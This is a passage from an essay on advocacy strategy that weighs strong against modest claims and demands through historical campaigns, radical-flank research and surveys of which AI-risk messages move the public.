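Two other events make it hard to credit the slogan. Around 60,000 enslaved people in Jamaica rose up in the winter of 1831–32, and reports of the authorities' brutal response led members of Parliament to call for emancipation to prevent more bloodshed. The 1832 election was also the first after a reform abolished most of the tiny constituencies where planters had placed their allies, so the same pledge would have achieved far less in 1824.

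### Fallout in children's teeth

Many campaigners against nuclear testing in the 1950s feared nuclear war above all, and hoped that a test ban would slow the arms race. But the claim that reached the public most effectively was about a more immediate danger, fallout, which is the radioactive material that nuclear explosions in the atmosphere scatter over the earth. It contains strontium-90, which behaves like calcium, so growing children take it into their bones and teeth.

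In St. Louis, scientists and volunteers collected baby teeth to measure strontium-90 from nuclear tests. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland* reports that children born there in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950. According to History News Network's *Children’s Teeth, Collected Decades Ago, Can Show the Damage of Nuclear Testing* (2021), the chemist Linus Pauling estimated that the tests up to 1958 would eventually cause about 1 million seriously defective children and 2 million deaths before or soon after birth. The physicist Edward Teller replied in *Life* magazine that radiation from tests "may conceivably be helpful". The government sent intelligence agencies and congressional investigators after the campaigners.

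President Kennedy adopted the campaigners' language. When he announced in July 1963 that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had agreed on a treaty, he spoke of children with cancer in their bones and leukaemia in their blood, as History News Network recounts. A doctor from Washington University presented the tooth results to the Senate, which approved the treaty 80 to 19.

The fallout campaign was only one cause of the treaty. Talks on a ban had begun in 1955, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says they sped up only after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had brought the two powers close to war. The campaign may have had more influence on what the treaty covered. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground, where a contained explosion releases very little fallout. These terms were enough to answer parents'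 complaint, and they also suited the governments, which could not agree on inspections to detect underground tests.

Judged by fallout, the treaty was a success. The strontium-90 in American baby teeth fell by half in four years. Judged by the arms race, it changed little:

| Nuclear tests | Number |
|---|---|
| All countries, all years | About 2,050 |
| In the atmosphere | 528 |
| Underground or under water | About 1,530 |
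| United States, to the end of 1963 | About 350 |
| United States, after 1963 | About 680 |

The atmospheric count comes from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, and the total is the sum of the country counts in Live Science's *How many nuclear bombs have been used?* The third row is the difference between them, and it is consistent with the United Nations estimate that three-quarters of Cold War tests took place underground. The United States therefore carried out about twice as many tests after the treaty as before it. Kennedy had promised senators a vigorous underground programme to win their votes. France and China, which did not sign, kept testing in the atmosphere for years.

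Public concern meanwhile fell sharply. The historian Paul Boyer reported in a 1984 article on American apathy about the bomb that 64% of Americans called nuclear war the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16% did in 1964. PeaceVoice's *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage* notes that the St. Louis committee stopped collecting teeth because it had apparently reached its goal, and soon dissolved.

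This looks like crowding out on a national scale, and a campaign about fallout was especially vulnerable because the treaty removed most of the harm people had complained about. But Boyer listed other causes, including the Vietnam War, which gave activists a more urgent issue. The Cuban crisis had also passed without a war, and relations with the Soviet Union had improved, so people had some reason to feel safer. We can't know how many people would have kept marching if Kennedy had failed to get a treaty.

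The 1963 test ban gave parents who feared leukaemia nearly everything they wanted, but it left campaigners who feared nuclear war with cleaner milk, a first agreement between the two powers and a much smaller movement. Whether that was a good bargain depends on whether a ban on all tests was achievable. The idea was not fanciful, since the governments had observed a moratorium on all testing from November 1958 to September 1961, according to the Acronym Institute. But the moratorium was voluntary, and the Soviet Union ended it with a series of huge explosions.

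### The nuclear freeze

The next mass movement against nuclear weapons tried something close to the mixed strategy described earlier, of pairing a stronger claim with a smaller demand. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms researcher, wrote a short *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with the missiles and aircraft built mainly to carry them.

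Forsberg hoped that a freeze would lead to deep cuts in weapons and eventually to a world in which countries kept armed forces only for defence. The freeze itself was a smaller demand, and it was easy to explain to people who knew nothing about missiles. It treated both sides alike, so supporters did not have to trust the Soviet Union or call for unilateral disarmament. But the movement did not soften its account of the danger. Doctors toured the country describing what a bomb would do to each city they spoke in.

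On June 12, 1982, between 700,000 and a million people gathered in New York's Central Park to oppose the arms race. That autumn the nuclear freeze was on the ballot in ten states, and voters approved it in nine.

Congress was harder to persuade. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, but only after weeks of amendments, one of which would have ended the freeze if arms reductions did not follow within a reasonable period. The resolution had no legal force, and later the same month the House released money for the MX, a new missile that a freeze would have stopped. The Senate rejected the freeze in October. In 1984 President Reagan, who opposed it, won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it.

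The wording that made the freeze popular also made it easy to support without much commitment. A member of Congress could vote for the resolution to please constituents and for the MX missile to please the Pentagon. Most voters liked the freeze, but few chose a president because of it. If the movement had asked only for Congress to cancel the MX, members would have found it harder to hide their opposition, but far fewer people would have rallied in Central Park over one missile.

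Historians disagree about whether the movement influenced Reagan. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of campaigns against the bomb, gives it much of the credit for turning him from confrontation to negotiation. Jeffrey Knopf argues that domestic pressure helped bring the administration into talks on long-range weapons. Those talks opened in June 1982, when the movement was near its peak. Paul Lettow argues that Reagan had long hated nuclear weapons and followed his own plan to build up first and bargain later. Others give most of the credit to Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985.

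The 1987 treaty eliminating the two countries' medium-range land-based missiles went further than a freeze because it destroyed existing weapons. But by then the movement had shrunk, and Gorbachev had made large concessions. The movement more plausibly influenced the opening of talks than the treaty five years later.

### "The Day After"

On November 20, 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war destroys Kansas City and survivors in nearby Lawrence slowly die of radiation sickness. Campaigners for the nuclear freeze hoped the film would win people over, and conservatives, who feared it would, tried to discredit it before it aired.

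Surveys before and after the broadcast found little change. William Adams and his colleagues at George Washington University reported that views on arms policy hardly moved. Some researchers found that viewers worried more about nuclear war or thought about it more often, at least for a while, but no policy gained a new majority as a result.

There are two plausible reasons. Most Americans already believed that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe, so the film had little room to change minds. It also contained no demand, so viewers could conclude that their country needed fewer missiles, or that it needed enough to deter an attack. In the discussion that the network broadcast right afterwards, Secretary of State George Shultz used the film to defend the government's policy.

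The film's most important viewer was Reagan, who saw it at Camp David in October and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Some historians count it among the influences behind his more conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union in January 1984. But the film strengthened his feelings without leading him to a particular policy. In the same diary entry, he resolved both to keep a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war.

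### Cap-and-trade, 2009 to 2010

Large American environmental groups took the opposite approach on climate change. They believed it threatened enormous damage and the country had to cut its emissions steeply. In 2007 several of them, including the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council, joined companies such as General Electric and Duke Energy in the U.S. Climate Action Partnership. Its members negotiated a plan business could accept, in which the government would cap total emissions and companies would trade permits to emit.

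The bill's supporters made both their demand and their claim more modest. To win over industries and members of Congress from coal states, the drafters agreed to give away most of the permits in the early years. Polls suggested that voters cared more about the economy than the climate, so supporters talked about green jobs and energy independence. The House passed the bill by 219 votes to 212 in June 2009. In July 2010 Senate leaders gave up without holding a vote.

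Theda Skocpol, a political scientist at Harvard, examined the failure in *Naming the Problem* (2013). She argued that the environmental groups had assumed a bargain among insiders would win over enough Republicans. But Republican voters had been turning against climate policy since about 2007, encouraged by conservative media and think tanks, and Republican politicians feared losing primary elections if they compromised. The groups had few organised supporters in the states who could push back. Their plan was also too complicated to inspire people, and most could not see what they would gain from it.

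Skocpol compared this with the campaign for health insurance reform, which Congress passed in the same period. The health reformers had an insider strategy too, but they had also built a national coalition of unions and community groups that kept up pressure when the bill was in trouble. For the climate, she recommended a simpler law that would charge companies for permits and use the money for regular payments to every citizen. People would then have a reason to defend the law and to notice attempts to weaken it.

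Joe Romm, a physicist who wrote a widely read climate blog, thought Skocpol blamed the environmentalists too much. He put more of the blame on President Obama's failure to fight for the bill, the fossil fuel industry's spending and weak press coverage. Other critics pointed to the recession, which pushed unemployment close to 10%, and to the Senate's rules. The health bill passed the Senate with the votes of all 60 members of the Democratic caucus and no Republicans. The climate bill's supporters could not count on several Democrats from coal or oil states, so they needed Republican votes, which organisers in Boston could do little to win.

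Later research supports part of this reply. Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated in 2019 that lobbying had lowered the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points, because companies that expected to lose from it lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain. That is a large effect, but Skocpol would also predict it if supporters had no organised public to counter the lobbyists.

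Her comparison with health reform is suggestive but not decisive, because health reform offered many people insurance, while a cap on emissions offered them higher energy prices and a benefit decades away. The cap failed even though an advocate had brought part of the industry along, so moderation doesn't guarantee success. But a stronger claim might not have won either, since nobody has explained how greater alarm would have changed the vote of a senator from a coal state such as West Virginia.

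Congress has still not passed a cap on emissions. Its largest climate law, passed in 2022, relied on subsidies for clean energy and needed no Republican votes. A Republican Congress repealed much of it in 2025.

### Marriage, from rights to love

The campaign for same-sex marriage changed its argument but kept its demand. In the 1990s, many supporters of gay rights thought it was too early to ask for marriage and preferred domestic partnerships or civil unions, which offered some or all of the legal benefits of marriage. Evan Wolfson, a lawyer who founded the organisation Freedom to Marry in 2003, thought advocates should ask for marriage and let politicians offer less if they wished. Others in the movement had a different objection to seeking marriage. The lawyer Paula Ettelbrick had argued in 1989 that it would force gay people to fit in with everyone else and would leave out those who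 lived differently.

For years the demand for same-sex marriage lost almost every public vote, and by the end of 2009 voters in about 30 states had rejected it. California's voters banned it in 2008, after a campaign in which the ban's opponents talked mainly about fairness and equal rights and showed few gay couples.

Advocates then studied the voters in the middle. People usually told researchers that couples like them got married for love and commitment, but when asked about gay couples, they more often mentioned rights and benefits or said they didn't know. Advocates had been encouraging the belief that gay couples married for rights and benefits by listing the legal benefits of marriage in their advertisements. In 2011 Freedom to Marry launched the Why Marriage Matters campaign, which used stories about long-lasting couples, often told by parents, grandparents or clergy. Some of these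 speakers described how they had changed their minds.

In November 2012, voters in Maine, Maryland and Washington approved same-sex marriage, and Minnesota's voters refused to ban it. Maine's voters had rejected same-sex marriage three years earlier. In June 2015, the Supreme Court established a right to same-sex marriage nationwide by five votes to four.

Talking about fallout was a weaker claim because a test ban could remove the fallout and leave the weapons. The message about love was gentler than the older argument for gay marriage, but it fitted the full demand better. Only marriage would satisfy someone who believed that gay couples wanted to marry for the same reasons as everyone else. The older argument risked a smaller settlement, because a civil union can provide hospital visits and tax benefits.

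The message's effect is harder to judge. In Gallup's polls, support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 44% in 2010, before the new campaign existed. It reached 60% in 2015, but more than half of that increase had appeared by May 2011, only a few months after the launch. More Americans also knew someone openly gay, and younger supporters were replacing older opponents. The message may have mattered most in close votes such as Maine's, where a change of a few points was enough to change the result.

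Adopting civil unions did not stop states from later legalizing same-sex marriage. Vermont introduced civil unions in 2000 and same-sex marriage in 2009, and Connecticut went from one to the other in three years. Even so, winning marriage left other demands unmet. Until the Supreme Court's 2020 ruling, employers in many states could legally fire gay workers for marrying.

Same-sex marriage also differed from the other causes in what it cost other people. Planters had to give up people they regarded as property, and coal companies would have had to pay for permits or close. Opponents of same-sex marriage had strong moral and religious objections, but few stood to lose money. A better story is unlikely to work as well for an advocate whose demand would ruin a large industry.

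### Five histories and no comparison

British slavery contains two separate choices, so the five histories make six campaigns:

| Campaign | What advocates said | What they demanded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slave trade, 1787–1807 | Mostly the full horror | Less than they wanted | Won after 20 years |
| Slavery, 1831–33 | The full horror | All they wanted | Won, with concessions |
| Nuclear tests, to 1963 | A more immediate harm | Less than many wanted | Partly won |
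| Nuclear freeze | The full horror | Less than they wanted | No law, influence disputed |
| Cap-and-trade | Jobs and energy independence | Less than they wanted | Lost |
| Same-sex marriage | Love and commitment | All they wanted | Won |

Both campaigns with a full demand won, but two cases are too few to show that full demands work. If such campaigns succeeded only half the time, both would still win in a quarter of such pairs. People also remember these two partly because they won. The Chartists, British workers who demanded votes for all men and five other reforms, presented petitions with over a million signatures in 1839 and more than 3 million in 1842. Parliament rejected both. If the table included the Chartists, it would no longer show full demands winning every time, although five of their six demands eventually became law.

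Isolating the effect of the choice would require seeing the same movement choose the other way, and there is seldom even a close comparison. The closest one for Dundas's amendment is Denmark, whose government decreed in 1792 that the Danish slave trade would end after a ten-year delay. The ban took effect in 1803, so a gradual ban could work, at least when an absolute monarchy set the date and no House of Lords could block it. France chose immediate abolition, ending slavery in its colonies in 1794, but Napoleon restored it in 1802.

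Advocates also consider their chances of success when choosing their demands. The committee of 1787 asked for less because it expected to lose if it asked for more. The Agency Committee demanded everything it wanted in 1831, a few months after a government more open to abolition had taken office. Any difference in their results therefore partly reflects the change in politics between 1787 and 1831. Modest demands may seem to bring slower results only because advocates choose them when the politics are unfavorable.

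## Can a movement make both claims at once?

The British antislavery movement made a strong demand and a weak one at the same time in 1824, when Heyrick demanded immediate emancipation while Buxton's society was asking Parliament for gradual emancipation. Some advocates think movements should do this on purpose. One group would tell the public how bad the danger is and demand whatever would remove it, while another would negotiate modest steps with officials. For example, the researcher could ask the legislator for DNA checks while a separate organisation campaigned outside his office for a ban on superintelligence.

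The legislator would hear about both groups, and his opinion of one might change his opinion of the other. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect. It is positive if a movement's radical groups raise support for its moderate ones, and negative if they lower it.

### How radicals could help or hurt moderates

The simplest way radicals could help is by making other proposals seem modest. After hearing from people who want to ban superintelligence, the legislator may be more comfortable with DNA checks.

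Radicals can also push officials to bargain with moderates. In his 1963 letter from Birmingham jail, Martin Luther King warned that if white Americans rejected nonviolent leaders like him, millions of black Americans would turn to black nationalism. An official who believes such a warning may deal with the moderates even if he dislikes them. But this works only if the radicals can do something he fears, such as stopping traffic or costing him votes. A group that only makes a more alarming claim has little to threaten him with.

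Attention is another possible benefit, since a protest can put an issue in the news and give moderates a chance to discuss it. The main danger is guilt by association, where people who dislike the radicals come to dislike the whole movement. Waging Nonviolence (2022) describes Extinction Rebellion's rush-hour disruption of a train station in a mainly working-class area. Ugly videos of the scene probably hurt the group, and may have hurt the wider British climate movement by making activists look like privileged middle-class people.

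The sociologist Herbert Haines introduced the term "radical flank effect" in 1984, in a study of donations to seven civil rights organisations between 1957 and 1970. He found that outside income rose greatly over the period and that moderate organisations gained the most, even as riots and the Black Power movement alarmed white Americans. This contradicted the common assumption that black militancy had driven white donors away. Two of the seven, the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee and the Congress of Racial Equality, did lose much of their support after they embraced Black Power.

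These figures are consistent with a positive effect, but they can't show whether donors found the moderates more reasonable by comparison or feared what would happen if the moderates failed. Donors may also have been responding to the movement's victories. Whether a group counts as radical also depends on what it is compared with. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest, counts King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference among the radicals in its summary of Haines. The group was radical compared with the older National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, but by 1967 it looked moderate compared with Black Power.

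### The Overton window

The Overton window is the range of policies that people consider respectable at a given time. Joseph Overton, who worked at a free-market think tank in Michigan, developed the idea in the 1990s. He thought that politicians who want to keep their jobs mostly choose policies inside the window, so anyone who wants something outside it has to change public opinion first. Activists often add that arguing for an extreme policy moves the window, which makes a moderate policy easier to pass.

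A political scientist tested part of this idea in six survey experiments published in 2017. Some respondents compared only mainstream policies, while others also saw an extreme one. Adding the extreme policy made the mainstream policy on the same side look more centrist and increased support for it.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a voter places herself at 50 on a scale from 0 (far left) to 100 (far right). She places a moderate left-wing policy at 30 and a moderate right-wing one at 65, so she prefers the right-wing policy, which is 15 points away rather than 20. After she hears about a far-left policy, the moderate left-wing policy seems to her to be at 38, only 12 points away, and she switches to it.

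Her own position is still 50. In the experiments, too, seeing an extreme policy changed where respondents thought the moderate policy stood, but there was no sign that it changed their own views on the issue. That is enough for an advocate who would be happy with the moderate policy. But if she thinks it inadequate, she needs the extreme policy to become respectable, and these experiments don't show that mentioning it has that effect. Her opponents can also make their moderate policy look better by proposing something extreme on their own side.

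### Radical tactics or radical claims?

A group can be radical in what it does or in what it asks for. Most radical groups are radical in both ways, so researchers who study real movements have trouble separating the two. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) separated them in two online experiments with 2,772 Americans.

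Participants first read about one group, whose agenda and tactics varied at random. In the animal rights experiment, the group wanted either to improve factory farms and reduce meat eating or to end all use of animals for food. Its members either marched peacefully or blocked traffic, poured blood and entrails over meat trucks, and sometimes advocated violence. In the climate experiment, the group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its members either held marches and teach-ins or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars.

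Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and said how much they supported it.

| First group | Support for moderate animal group (7-point scale) | Support for moderate climate group (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful, moderate agenda | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Peaceful, radical agenda | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Extreme tactics, moderate agenda | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Extreme tactics, radical agenda | 5.17 | 72.8 |

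Extreme tactics by the first group raised support for the moderate group by about 0.14 standard deviations in both experiments. A radical agenda had no significant effect on support in either. Its one clear benefit was that people identified slightly more with the moderate group in the animal rights experiment, but not in the climate one.

Simpson and colleagues found signs of contrast. When the first group used extreme tactics, participants saw the moderate group as less radical, felt more similar to its members and supported it more. The researchers suspect that agendas matter less than tactics because outsiders trust what a group does, such as throwing stones, more than what it writes in a mission statement.

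This counts against the proposal to divide the work, because the second row of the table represents that arrangement, with one group making a radical demand by peaceful means and another asking for less. The moderate group did slightly better in that row than in the first, but if the groups of participants were about equal in size, neither difference between the rows is large enough to rule out chance.

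The radicals also lost a lot of support. In the animal rights experiment, a radical agenda cut support for the radical group from 4.46 to 2.53, while extreme tactics cut it from 3.94 to 2.99. The agenda therefore reduced support about twice as much as the tactics did, without clearly helping the moderates.

The agendas may have been less shocking than the tactics. In the climate experiment, the radical agenda made the first group's agenda seem 26 points more radical, while the extreme tactics made its tactics seem 46 points more radical. If each of those points had raised support for the moderates equally, the radical agenda would have raised it by about 2.2 points. The measured increase was 0.5 points, with a margin of error of nearly 3 points, so the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit.

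The Overton experiments did find a benefit from extreme proposals. Their participants chose between policies, whereas Simpson and colleagues asked people to judge organisations, which may explain the difference. If so, a radical demand might help a moderate bill more than it helps a moderate group recruit members.

Neither set of experiments varied a factual claim. A group can make a stronger demand, such as ending fossil fuel use within a year, without claiming that climate change is more dangerous. The closest evidence on claims is the finding described earlier that people changed their beliefs more when an extreme message came before a moderate one, so contrast may work for claims too.

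But claims can contradict each other in a way that demands don't. A legislator can fund DNA checks now and forbid superintelligence later, but if one group tells him the chance of extinction is 90% and another says 5%, he may conclude that nobody knows and ignore them both.

### Does the effect hold up?

Dasch, Bellm and colleagues ran two similar experiments before seeing Simpson's results (*The Radical Flank*, 2024). They too made the flank radical in its methods, not its demands. In the first experiment, 485 people in Britain read an invented newspaper article about protests against a university that had cut back on sustainable catering. Support for a peaceful group was 4.12 on a seven-point scale when a second group was violent, and 3.36 when both were peaceful. The difference is half a standard deviation, more than three times the effect Simpson found.

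The second experiment, with 455 Americans and a campaign against fracking, gave a different result. The peaceful group gained only 0.16 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The violent group had less support when it appeared beside a peaceful group (1.91) than beside another violent one (2.70). Dasch and colleagues suggest that the peaceful group's gain may have been real but too small for their sample to detect. This is plausible, since Simpson found an effect of about the same size with several times as many participants.

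The largest experiment found that extreme protests did not benefit a more moderate group. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports on a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens, who either read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, or were in a control group. The more extreme the protest, the more it reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. If the five groups of participants were equal in size, each had about 1,600 people, enough to detect an effect as large as Simpson's.

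Researchers also disagree about whether extreme protest damages the cause. Simpson and colleagues found no loss of support for climate policy or animal welfare. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two smaller studies, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which extreme tactics put people off the activists but not the wider movement. The French study deserves more weight than either because it was larger, though it comes from one country during a dispute over climate reforms.

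Even a positive effect may be too small to justify dividing the work. In the example of the million listeners, a gain of 0.14 standard deviations would raise the share who accept the weaker claim from 50% to about 56%, and its active supporters from 5,000 to about 5,600. But two groups have to share the movement's money. If each can reach only half a million people, the stronger claim brings in 5,000 active supporters and the weaker one about 2,800. The total of about 7,800 is more than the 5,000 from making only the weaker claim, but less than the 10,000 from making only the stronger one.

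A better reason to divide the work is that some campaigns need two kinds of support. A legislator may act only if a few thousand people keep writing to him and most other voters don't mind.

### Just Stop Oil

Just Stop Oil, a British climate group founded in 2022, is the best-studied recent example of a radical flank. It became famous that October when two members threw soup at a Van Gogh painting. It used extreme tactics to make a fairly modest demand, that the government stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects.

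For Waging Nonviolence's *The method behind Just Stop Oil’s madness* (2023), a researcher interviewed 12 members of Just Stop Oil. The group first planned to apply pressure directly. One organiser recalled that 12 terminals supplied 80% of the country's petrol, and that the group hoped 3,000 people could hold them for three weeks and force ministers to respond. Members thought the modest demand would balance the radical tactics. One said people would "hate the messenger, but they'll get the message". The press mostly ignored the blockades, so the group turned to spectacle, and members began talking about helping organisations such as Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth.

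Social Change Lab tested whether it helped. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,741 people on November 4, 2022, just before Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. It surveyed 1,415 of them again between November 14 and 21. The share who supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9% between the two surveys.

People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased most also tended to become more favourable to Friends of the Earth. Each extra point of awareness was associated with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth and 0.14 points more identification with it. Both links were statistically significant but small. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points and average support by 0.06. Even if the link is causal, the rise in awareness would explain only about 0.02 points of the rise in support, or about a third.

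The link may not be causal. The United Nations climate conference in Egypt overlapped with the protests, and people who followed the news more closely that fortnight may have learned more about both groups. Social Change Lab replies that awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with support for Friends of the Earth but not for climate policy, whereas general climate news should have raised support for both. That pattern is some evidence of a causal link, but it doesn't replace a control group. The survey also asked about the two organisations one after the other, which may have sharpened the contrast. Markus Ostarek and his co-authors published a journal article on the surveys in 2024.

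Social Change Lab found some signs of polarisation. People who knew more about Just Stop Oil tended to support climate policy more if they already identified with Friends of the Earth, and less if they didn't. This pattern was clear in overall levels of awareness and support, but it was not statistically significant for changes during the campaign, so the protests may not have caused it.

The surveys provide little evidence about stronger claims because the two organisations differed mainly in tactics. The questionnaire, *Radical Flank Effect Survey Questions*, treats a ban on new oil and gas licences as a demand of both.

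*Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) examines the group's whole three-year campaign. Just Stop Oil got far more coverage than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth. In April 2023, it overshadowed a climate march at least a hundred times the size of its largest protest. After a surge in coverage of the group, the number of newspaper articles mentioning oil or gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August. This fits the idea that radicals draw attention to an issue, although the government's plans for new licences were also in the news.

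The coverage did less to explain what Just Stop Oil wanted. In April 2022, 19 of the 27 *Guardian* articles that mentioned the group stated its demand clearly. In June 2023, only 2 of 34 did. When Berglund and colleagues questioned 250 people that July, 83% had heard of the group, but only 7% (17 people) could say with reasonable accuracy that it opposed new fossil fuel production rather than all use of fossil fuels. The sample was not representative, but the result suggests that a modest demand can't balance radical tactics if hardly anyone knows what the demand is.

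Public support for a ban on new licences fell between May and July 2023, then recovered by February 2025. Berglund and his co-authors attribute the fall to the Conservative government's arguments about energy security, because it occurred mostly among Conservative voters. In March 2025, Just Stop Oil announced that it would end its disruptive protests and said it had won its demand. The Labour Party, by then in government, had promised to ban new licences, but nobody can tell whether it would have made that promise without Just Stop Oil. Several of the group's members had received prison sentences of four or five years.

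The fossil fuel divestment campaign comes closer to testing a radical demand without radical tactics. From 2012, the writer Bill McKibben and his organisation 350.org urged American universities to sell their investments in fossil fuel companies. In a 2019 analysis of news coverage, Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman found that divestment gained limited ground in the debate, while less radical ideas that had been marginal, such as a carbon tax, gained attention and legitimacy. The study measured newspaper coverage rather than public support, and other events could have contributed to the change. Still, it suggests that a radical demand can benefit more moderate policies by changing the subject of debate.

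### Whose concerns drop out?

So far, radicals have been judged by whether they help moderates. *Resonance and Radicalism* (2003), by the sociologist Myra Marx Ferree, compares feminist arguments about abortion in the United States and Germany, and it offers another reason to want radicals. Ferree calls an argument resonant if it fits ideas that a country's courts and political institutions already accept, and radical if it doesn't. Resonant arguments win more attention and allies, but they leave some people out.

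In the United States, the Supreme Court had based the right to abortion on privacy, so people responded to the argument that the government should not interfere with a woman's choice. That argument did little for women who couldn't afford an abortion, because a right to be left alone does not oblige the government to pay for one. In 1980, the Court upheld a ban on federal funding for most abortions for poor women.

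In 1975, Germany's constitutional court ruled that the state had a duty to protect fetal life. The claim that the state should protect and support pregnant women in difficulty resonated there. The claim that a woman should decide for herself was radical, and feminists who made it were marginalized. The same argument was therefore mainstream in one country and radical in the other.

Ferree argues that some activists choose radical language, despite knowing its disadvantages, because they want to change which ideas a country accepts. If everyone in a movement uses the resonant language, nobody speaks for the people it leaves out. A movement could solve this problem by dividing the work, so that one group wins what is possible now while another keeps those people's concerns in view.

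A positive radical flank effect strengthens the moderates, not the radicals. In Haines's study, moderate organisations gained donors while two that had become more radical lost them. In Dasch's second experiment, the violent group did worse alongside a peaceful one. An advocate who thinks the moderate demand is nearly adequate should welcome this, but one who thinks it would leave most of the danger in place may find she has mainly helped people who want to settle for less.

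### Can the public tell the groups apart?

Contrast with radicals helps moderates only if people see them as two groups. If people see one group, they are more likely to blame the moderates for what the radicals say and do. Simpson's participants read separate descriptions of two groups with different names, one straight after the other, which made the difference easy to notice. The researchers warn that people who hear about the groups weeks apart may be more likely to treat them as one.

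Opponents have good reason to encourage this. Grant Shapps, the Conservative energy secretary, called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil", although Labour's leader and its finance spokeswoman had both called the group "pathetic". Labour's position was awkward because it shared the group's demand for a ban on new licences, and newspapers reported on its links with Dale Vince, a businessman who had donated to both. Moderates can criticise radicals in public, and Simpson and colleagues think this could strengthen the contrast, but opponents can easily respond by pointing to a shared donor or a shared demand.

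It is less clear how far apart moderates and radicals should be. In Dasch's fracking experiment, the article said the two groups had split over tactics, yet the moderates gained less than in the catering experiment, where the article mentioned no split. The experiments differed in other ways too, and researchers who study real movements disagree about whether moderates do better when they keep their distance from radicals or work closely with them.

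Attention and contrast also call for different behaviour. The University of Hamburg's *Study of the month* suggests that radical and moderate groups emphasise the grievances they share, so that both can benefit from the attention radicals attract. But the more alike they sound, the weaker the contrast between them. They could perhaps agree publicly about the problem while differing visibly in their methods. That would suit Friends of the Earth and Just Stop Oil better than two peaceful groups that differ only in how serious they think a danger is.

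A movement's size probably matters too. Social Change Lab thinks the effect may work best in large movements such as the climate movement, where the public can more easily distinguish the factions. In a small field, the same few people may fund, staff and advise both groups. The writer Anton Leicht objects that AI safety organisations are too closely linked for outsiders to tell them apart. Before relying on a radical group, a moderate group can test whether people distinguish the two with a cheap survey that asks a few hundred people to name each group's demand.

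## Which messages about AI risk move the public?

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that for about a decade, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. Campaigners now want to reach the public too, but they disagree about what to tell it. The campaign group ControlAI spreads its warning about extinction through people who make social media videos. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, thinks that harms closer to people's own lives will move more of the public.

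### Two tests that put extinction last

Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala of Seismic tested this idea in October 2025 with two co-authors from other organisations. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. They asked 1,063 Americans 15 questions each. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and participants picked the most and least compelling. The team wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

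A message's score rises when people pick it as the most compelling and falls when they pick it as the least compelling, so a score of zero means they picked it equally often as each. Messages about jobs had the highest average score, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk had the lowest. Existential risk ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

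Three messages are a small sample for a theme. The mental health theme would have averaged zero without one message that did very badly, in which a speaker calls AI a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Better messages about extinction might also have scored higher, although Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that the theme generally mattered more than the wording.

Social Change Lab, which ran the surveys about Just Stop Oil, got a similar result from a randomised trial in Britain in March 2026, which it describes in Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*. The researchers measured how willing 3,467 participants were to act after reading arguments about AI's harms. There were 11 arguments, on subjects such as job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and extinction. The argument about environmental damage did best and the one about extinction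 did worst. On an index that sets the environment at 100, job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14.

The two tests ranked different messages first partly because they didn't include all the same messages. Trippenbach and colleagues didn't test a message about the environment, and Social Change Lab didn't test one about children and chatbots. The results for jobs are harder to reconcile, since the message about jobs came first in America but did much less well in Britain. Trippenbach's focus groups suggest one reason. Participants cared deeply about losing their jobs, but they often thought it was up to them to retrain and seldom saw job loss as a reason for political action.

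Messages about extinction came last in both countries, with two different methods. This is the most solid finding here, but its implications depend on what the tests measured.

### What a ranking can show

Trippenbach and colleagues used a forced choice, which only compares messages with each other. They therefore learned which of the 18 messages Americans prefer, but not whether any of them causes action. The top-ranked message could have no effect on how many people contact their representatives, and even the lowest-ranked could double that number.

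A ranking also doesn't show how strongly people prefer one message to another. In the example of the million listeners, more people would probably pick the weaker claim if they had to choose between the two, although the stronger one produces twice as many active supporters.

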